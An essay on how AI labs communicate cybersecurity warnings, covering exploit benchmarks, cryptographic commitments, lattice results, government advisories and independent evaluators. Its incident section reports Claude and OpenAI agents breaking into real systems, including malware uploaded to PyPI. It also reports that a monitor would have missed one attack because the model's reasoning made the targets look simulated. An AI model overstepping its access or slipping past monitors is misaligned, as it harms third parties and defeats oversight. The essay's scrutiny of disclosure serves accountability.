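In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) call the model "strikingly capable" at computer security. Nobody can check that phrase, but the Anthropic researchers also give a comparison. They asked an older model, Opus 4.6, to turn flaws in Firefox into working attacks, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos succeeded 181 times. According to a footnote, the target was a test version of Firefox without some of the browser's usual defences, so Mythos did not break into 181 real computers. The exact number of attempts would have helped readers judge the success rate, since 181 successes is 72% of 250 attempts but only 20% of 900.

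A baseline like this shows rivals how good the lab's models are, and it can make a new model look like a small improvement. Error rates are harder to publish, because somebody has to check a sample by hand and customers then learn how often the product is wrong. Mythos's system card gave no false-positive rate, as flyingpenguin complained. Carlini and colleagues did report that contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity ratings in 89% of 198 cases, though the sample was not random.

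Such details can persuade a sceptic. thinkingaides, in *Phase Shift*, had seen only "hype and fear-mongering" in the rumours about Mythos, but took the technical report seriously because of the 89% figure, the digital fingerprints of unpublished flaws, and Anthropic's admission that Mythos sometimes failed to produce a working attack. The admission is probably the best reason, because someone trying only to sell Mythos would have left it out.

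A warning should also distinguish present danger from future danger. When Anthropic announced in July 2026 that Mythos had found new attacks on two encryption methods, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) stated in its opening summary that the attacks "do not currently affect any production systems". That statement may have reduced press coverage, but it saved security teams unnecessary work.

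A warning that gives a probability should also explain how it was reached. Nairobi Law Monthly notes that Evan Hubinger, whose post put the risk of extinction above 10%, did not spell out how AI might attack people. A year earlier, he had taken part in a much more careful assessment. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that Anthropic's models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. It examined the models' abilities, behaviour and safeguards, and then the most likely routes to disaster. Hubinger and a colleague reviewed the report internally, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed it independently. Both sets of reviewers saw extra evidence, accepted the conclusion and criticised parts of the argument. Anthropic published both reviews.

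Bowman and colleagues concluded that the risk was "very low, but not completely negligible", which could mean one in a thousand or one in a million. A number would have been more useful, because readers who disagreed with one step could have changed that step and recalculated the total. The report was also slow to come out. It was published in late October but described the risk that summer, with only limited discussion of newer models.

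### Advice, sales and a date

In August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks that use AI. The letter called for "collective action", according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). A hospital's IT manager can do more with the advice Carlini and colleagues gave in April, which was to turn on automatic updates, install security fixes faster, search the hospital's own code with models already on sale, and plan for a serious flaw in old, unsupported software. Frightening messages also seem to work better when they include something people can do. A company that gives specific advice risks blame if the advice is wrong, which may be why calls for collective action are popular.

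The letter's forecast would be easier to judge if it included a date and a measure. For example, "By August 2027, attackers using AI will have shut down at least five hospitals for a day or more" could be proved wrong, so readers would learn more from it than from "months". The companies would then have to publish the result.

Companies should keep sales pitches out of their warnings. The technical post about Mythos mentions an upcoming Claude Opus model and ends by advertising jobs, as OpenAI's GPT-2 post did seven years earlier. Axios reported that in September OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity while promising to release it broadly. Moving the job advertisements to another page would be easy. Separating a warning from a launch is harder, because customers need to know about the danger when they decide whether to buy.

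### Proving a claim without helping thieves

The best proof that a model has found a flaw in a bank's software is a description of the flaw, but an attacker could use that description too. Coordinated disclosure addresses this by delaying publication of the details so that the software maker can fix the flaw first. When Anthropic announced Mythos, software makers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the possible flaws it had found, and Carlini and colleagues conceded that withholding details of the rest made some claims "difficult to verify".

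A company can show its evidence privately to people able to judge it. HAWK, one of the methods that Mythos attacked in July, is a proposed system for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. Anthropic had told HAWK's designers in June, according to Qtonic Quantum, and they withdrew the scheme 17 hours after the attack became public. They had good reason to look for a mistake in Anthropic's work, so their withdrawal is much better evidence than Anthropic's word.

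The Hacker News (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that the work needed to recover a secret key from the smallest version of HAWK fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, about 67 million times less. The two larger versions also became weaker but remained impractical to attack. Cryptography Engineering (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green's blog, explains that anyone can check the attack on the smallest version by running the code for a few hours and seeing whether it recovers keys. Anthropic's other July result, a faster attack on a weakened form of the common cipher AES, was harder to check. A computer can verify each step of a proof, but a human expert often has to make sure the proof is about the right claim.

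Nobody depended on HAWK yet, so publishing the attack endangered no one. For a flaw in software that people use, a company can first publish a cryptographic commitment, as Anthropic did for its Mythos findings. The commitment is a short string of characters that a hash function computes from a file describing the flaw. Others can't work back from the string to the description, and the company can't realistically find a different file that gives the same string. Anthropic promised to reveal the files behind its Mythos commitments no later than 135 days after telling the software's makers about the flaws. Until then, outsiders can't check the files, which Carlini and colleagues admit "could be empty".

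A company could also mislead people by committing to 100 predictions and revealing only the five that came true, so it should promise at the start to reveal them all. Very short files can be guessed. If a file contained only the name of an encryption method, anyone could put the few dozen likely names through the same hash function and see which one matched. Adding a long random number to the file prevents this.

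In March 2026, Google claimed that a quantum computer could break a common form of encryption with 1,175 logical qubits, the basic units of such a machine. Experts had expected it to need at least 20 times as many. To keep its method secret, Google published a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that shows a claim is true without showing why. Bischoff reports in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* that other researchers soon found a fault that let them prove false claims as well. Google corrected the fault in April, but its method had stayed secret for only a few days.

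Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a way for a company to prove which model wrote an answer. This could help show that a model, not a member of staff, produced an impressive result. It would not by itself show how much people had helped the model first, which was what the public most needed to know about GPT-4 and the hired worker.

### The lattice papers of November 2026

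Most encryption on the internet relies partly on mathematical problems that ordinary computers are not expected to solve in any reasonable time. A large quantum computer could solve them, so NIST, the American agency that sets encryption standards, has approved replacements, called post-quantum cryptography, that should resist quantum attacks. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, hide secrets in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

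*Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that unreleased Claude models found a new quantum attack on some lattice problems. Anthropic showed the work to several cryptographers on 16 November and published it on 30 November. Anthropic also linked to an assessment by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 experts.

CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains why the attack doesn't break the standards. The attack's advantage grows with the size of the blocks that make up the lattice, but ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep the block size fixed and get stronger by using more blocks. Even against the weakest versions of the standards, the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps on a quantum computer. For comparison, the observable universe contains roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms. The panel expected somebody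 to improve the attack soon but did not know whether the improvements would matter in practice.

CIRG advised users to keep moving to post-quantum cryptography, because a quantum computer could break the older systems far more easily. It recommended the highest security level that each application can support, combinations of methods that rely on different mathematics, and systems in which engineers can quickly replace a broken part. On 3 December NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its standards, and told organisations to speed up the move. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, gave separate answers to people who already used the standards and people who planned to.

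This was close to an ideal warning. Anthropic said the results had no practical consequences for today's security but lowered its long-term confidence in the kind of lattice that both standards use, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Outside experts assessed the attack's severity the day it became public, and users knew what to do.

Anthropic's disclosure still had two weaknesses. First, AI and security researchers spent days before publication speculating about a "bombshell" breakthrough in encryption. Second, the disclosure did not make clear how much effort Anthropic had spent. The panel also wants labs to report what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent. Anthropic said it had found no better way to attack mainstream lattice systems with ordinary computers, which is reassuring if its models tried for months but much less so if they tried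 for an afternoon.

### What the labs withheld in December

On 2 December American officials gave a much vaguer warning. The National Security Agency (NSA) and two other cybersecurity bodies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting encryption "currently in use", but that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA also told operators of classified and military networks to switch quickly to post-quantum encryption.

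Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that each company had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly told the government. The weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies named no algorithm and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also said they would replace their own vulnerable encryption by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned. Doing so would be better evidence of their concern than anything else in the statement, because the work is expensive and hardly anyone outside the companies will notice it.

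Withholding the algorithm's name may have achieved little. The NSA's guidance listed the encryption methods that operators should look for, and its wording covered the 256-bit elliptic curves that protect much of the web but not RSA, another common method. On the day the guidance came out, Valsorda (2026), who maintains widely used encryption software, concluded from this in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that the curves were likely broken or much weaker than experts had thought. A hostile government's mathematicians can read the same list. Useful advice will often reveal roughly where a weakness is, though an attacker still has to find a way to exploit it.

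Most people had less information to act on. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, told people "do not ignore this" but then only told them to follow the NSA's guidelines, which Shostack (2026), in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*, found unclear. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, understands that the experts who know the details have had to promise secrecy, and fears that panicked, rushed upgrades will take down important systems. Soghoian also notes that NIST's reassurance seems to cover only the published lattice work.

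The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, gave a more usable warning on 6 December. *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (Abrams, 2026) reports that the foundation identified a system that today's computers could attack, urged users of the privacy app Tornado Cash to withdraw their money, and said that the blockchain and ordinary wallets were safe. The labs had a better excuse for being vague, because people can withdraw money in minutes, but replacing the web's encryption will take months or years.

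The labs could still have asked a panel like CIRG to examine the findings in confidence and publish an estimate of what an attack would cost and who should act quickly. They could also have published a cryptographic commitment to their methods, to settle any later argument about who knew what and when. But the decision may not have been entirely theirs. They consulted the government closely about what to disclose, and Soghoian cites a Reuters report that the NSA has shut down their AI research on cryptography. The agency has proposed that any further work require security clearances and give it a "first look" at the findings.

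### When the lab's own models do the damage

Incident reports are less flattering to a model than reports that it found a weakness in somebody else's encryption. Anthropic has described four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises built by an outside partner. The prompts described a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the models online. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library of code. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.

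A company can publish a first report quickly if it describes what happened and leaves the reasons for later. On 30 July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic reported three incidents and suggested that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. The search had missed a fourth incident, which staff found in August while collecting transcripts for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. It changed its explanation because Mythos 5 had disregarded plenty of evidence that its targets were real. The company wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims" about what Claude believed, and released the Mythos 5 transcript for others to study.

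Government officials wanted to hear about the incidents sooner. Curi reports that Amodei attended a gathering with President Trump in late September but did not disclose incidents that had affected government websites. Anthropic told officials on Thursday 8 October and then published a blog post on a Friday evening. "They were hiding the ball," one official said. Anthropic replied that it had briefed the White House and the affected agencies once its reviews were complete. This is a weak excuse because an agency can start checking its website for damage before the attack is fully explained. The companies are right that the government's process for reporting incidents is unclear. A deadline for telling victims and a later one for telling the public would help both sides.

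OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June one of its agents broke into an Australian Medicare data portal, but the government did not hear about it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted it could have reacted sooner to prevent its models' attack on Hugging Face.

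These disclosures don't look like planned publicity. An advertiser might mention that Claude got into a security company, but would surely leave out the botched set-up and the missed incident. Anthropic also reported that one of its new monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the targets as simulated. Friday evening is also a strange time to publish something meant to attract attention. Serazio's milder version of the charge still holds, since readers still learn that the models can break into real companies.

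A simpler explanation is that the labs could not have kept the incidents secret for long. Anthropic had notified the victims, who could talk, and would soon have to describe its risks in a prospectus. A company in that position might well disclose late, at a quiet time and in detail, which is roughly what Anthropic did.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Outsiders with enough access could catch a lab's mistakes earlier. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). A rival has the skill and the motive to find faults, but each company tested only models the other had already released.

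Both labs now let evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic set out its terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) and OpenAI in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026):

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each group |
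| Right to publish | Anthropic cannot veto reports | The groups publish independently |
| What the lab can hold back | Narrow redactions | Confidential information, and it can request delays |

METR's terms at Anthropic look better, because people with an employee's access may notice problems that nobody asked them to look for. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI has let in more groups, so it is less likely that all of them will miss the same problem. OpenAI's right to request delays could matter a lot, because a warning about a model is much less useful once the model is on sale.

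METR is also investigating Anthropic's four incidents under a separate agreement, for an initial eight weeks. It can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's staff may share confidential information with it.

In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from Britain's AISI. The report remains unconfirmed. In a BBC story republished by Nairobi Law Monthly, the government would not comment on the claim and said only that it "continues to collaborate closely" with companies including Anthropic. Neil Lawrence, a professor at the University of Cambridge, found the report credible, but he was guessing that the American government might want less cooperation with its allies. Anthropic's account of its incidents mentions that AISI tested Claude Mythos 5, so the company had not shut the institute out altogether, though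 the report may have been about a later model. A lab could prevent such arguments by listing in each system card who tested the model, which version they had and for how long.

### "Too dangerous to release", rewritten

Suppose an invented lab publishes this announcement:

> Today we are announcing Corvus, the most powerful AI model ever built. Corvus can break into almost any bank. It has found thousands of flaws that human experts missed for decades. We have decided that it is too dangerous to release, so only a small group of trusted partners will have access. The world has months to prepare. To ask about becoming a partner, contact our sales team.

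A more useful version might read:

> Our new model, Corvus, took control of 6 out of 20 simulated bank networks. Our previous model managed 1, and a team of professional testers managed 9 in the same time. Nobody was defending the networks, and we don't know how Corvus would do against a bank whose staff were fighting back. Corvus also reported 1,200 possible flaws in software that banks use. An outside firm checked 200 of the reports, chosen at random, and found that 168 were real, 60 of them serious. We have published a digital fingerprint of every report, and will publish each report within 135 days of telling the software's maker. For now, only the 30 organisations that maintain this software can use Corvus, and they will not pay for it. Banks should install updates to the software within two days. Their customers don't need to do anything. We think there is a 70% chance that a freely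 downloadable model will match these results by the end of 2027, and our technical report explains how we reached that figure. An independent institute has tested Corvus and can publish its findings without our approval. In January 2028 we will report which of our claims were wrong.

The revised warning drops the boast about the most powerful model ever built because it doesn't help a bank judge the danger. It replaces "almost any bank" with a test result and two baselines. The sales team would probably object most to the second baseline, because it shows that a bank can already hire people who do better than Corvus. If Corvus is far cheaper than those people, or criminals could run a thousand copies of it at once, the lab should say so, since that would be a better reason for alarm than its score. The sentence about undefended networks keeps readers from assuming that a real bank would be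 as easy to break into.

The lab has replaced the claim of "thousands of flaws" with a sample that has an error rate. If 84% of the 1,200 reports are right, Corvus has found about 1,000 real flaws, of which about 360 are serious. The lab has committed to every report, so it can't later reveal only the best ones.

The warning now lists who can use the model and what they pay, instead of calling it "too dangerous to release". The list also answers the suspicion that the lab is using scarcity as a selling point. Banks and their customers get separate instructions because they can do different things, and telling customers to do nothing may prevent some panic. The invitation to contact the sales team should go on a separate page.

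The warning "The world has months to prepare" is now a forecast with a probability, a date and a result that anyone can check. The lab takes a real risk by agreeing to the independent institute's terms, because the institute may contradict it in public. The promise to report mistakes in 2028 requires nothing of the lab today, so readers should give it little weight until the lab keeps it.
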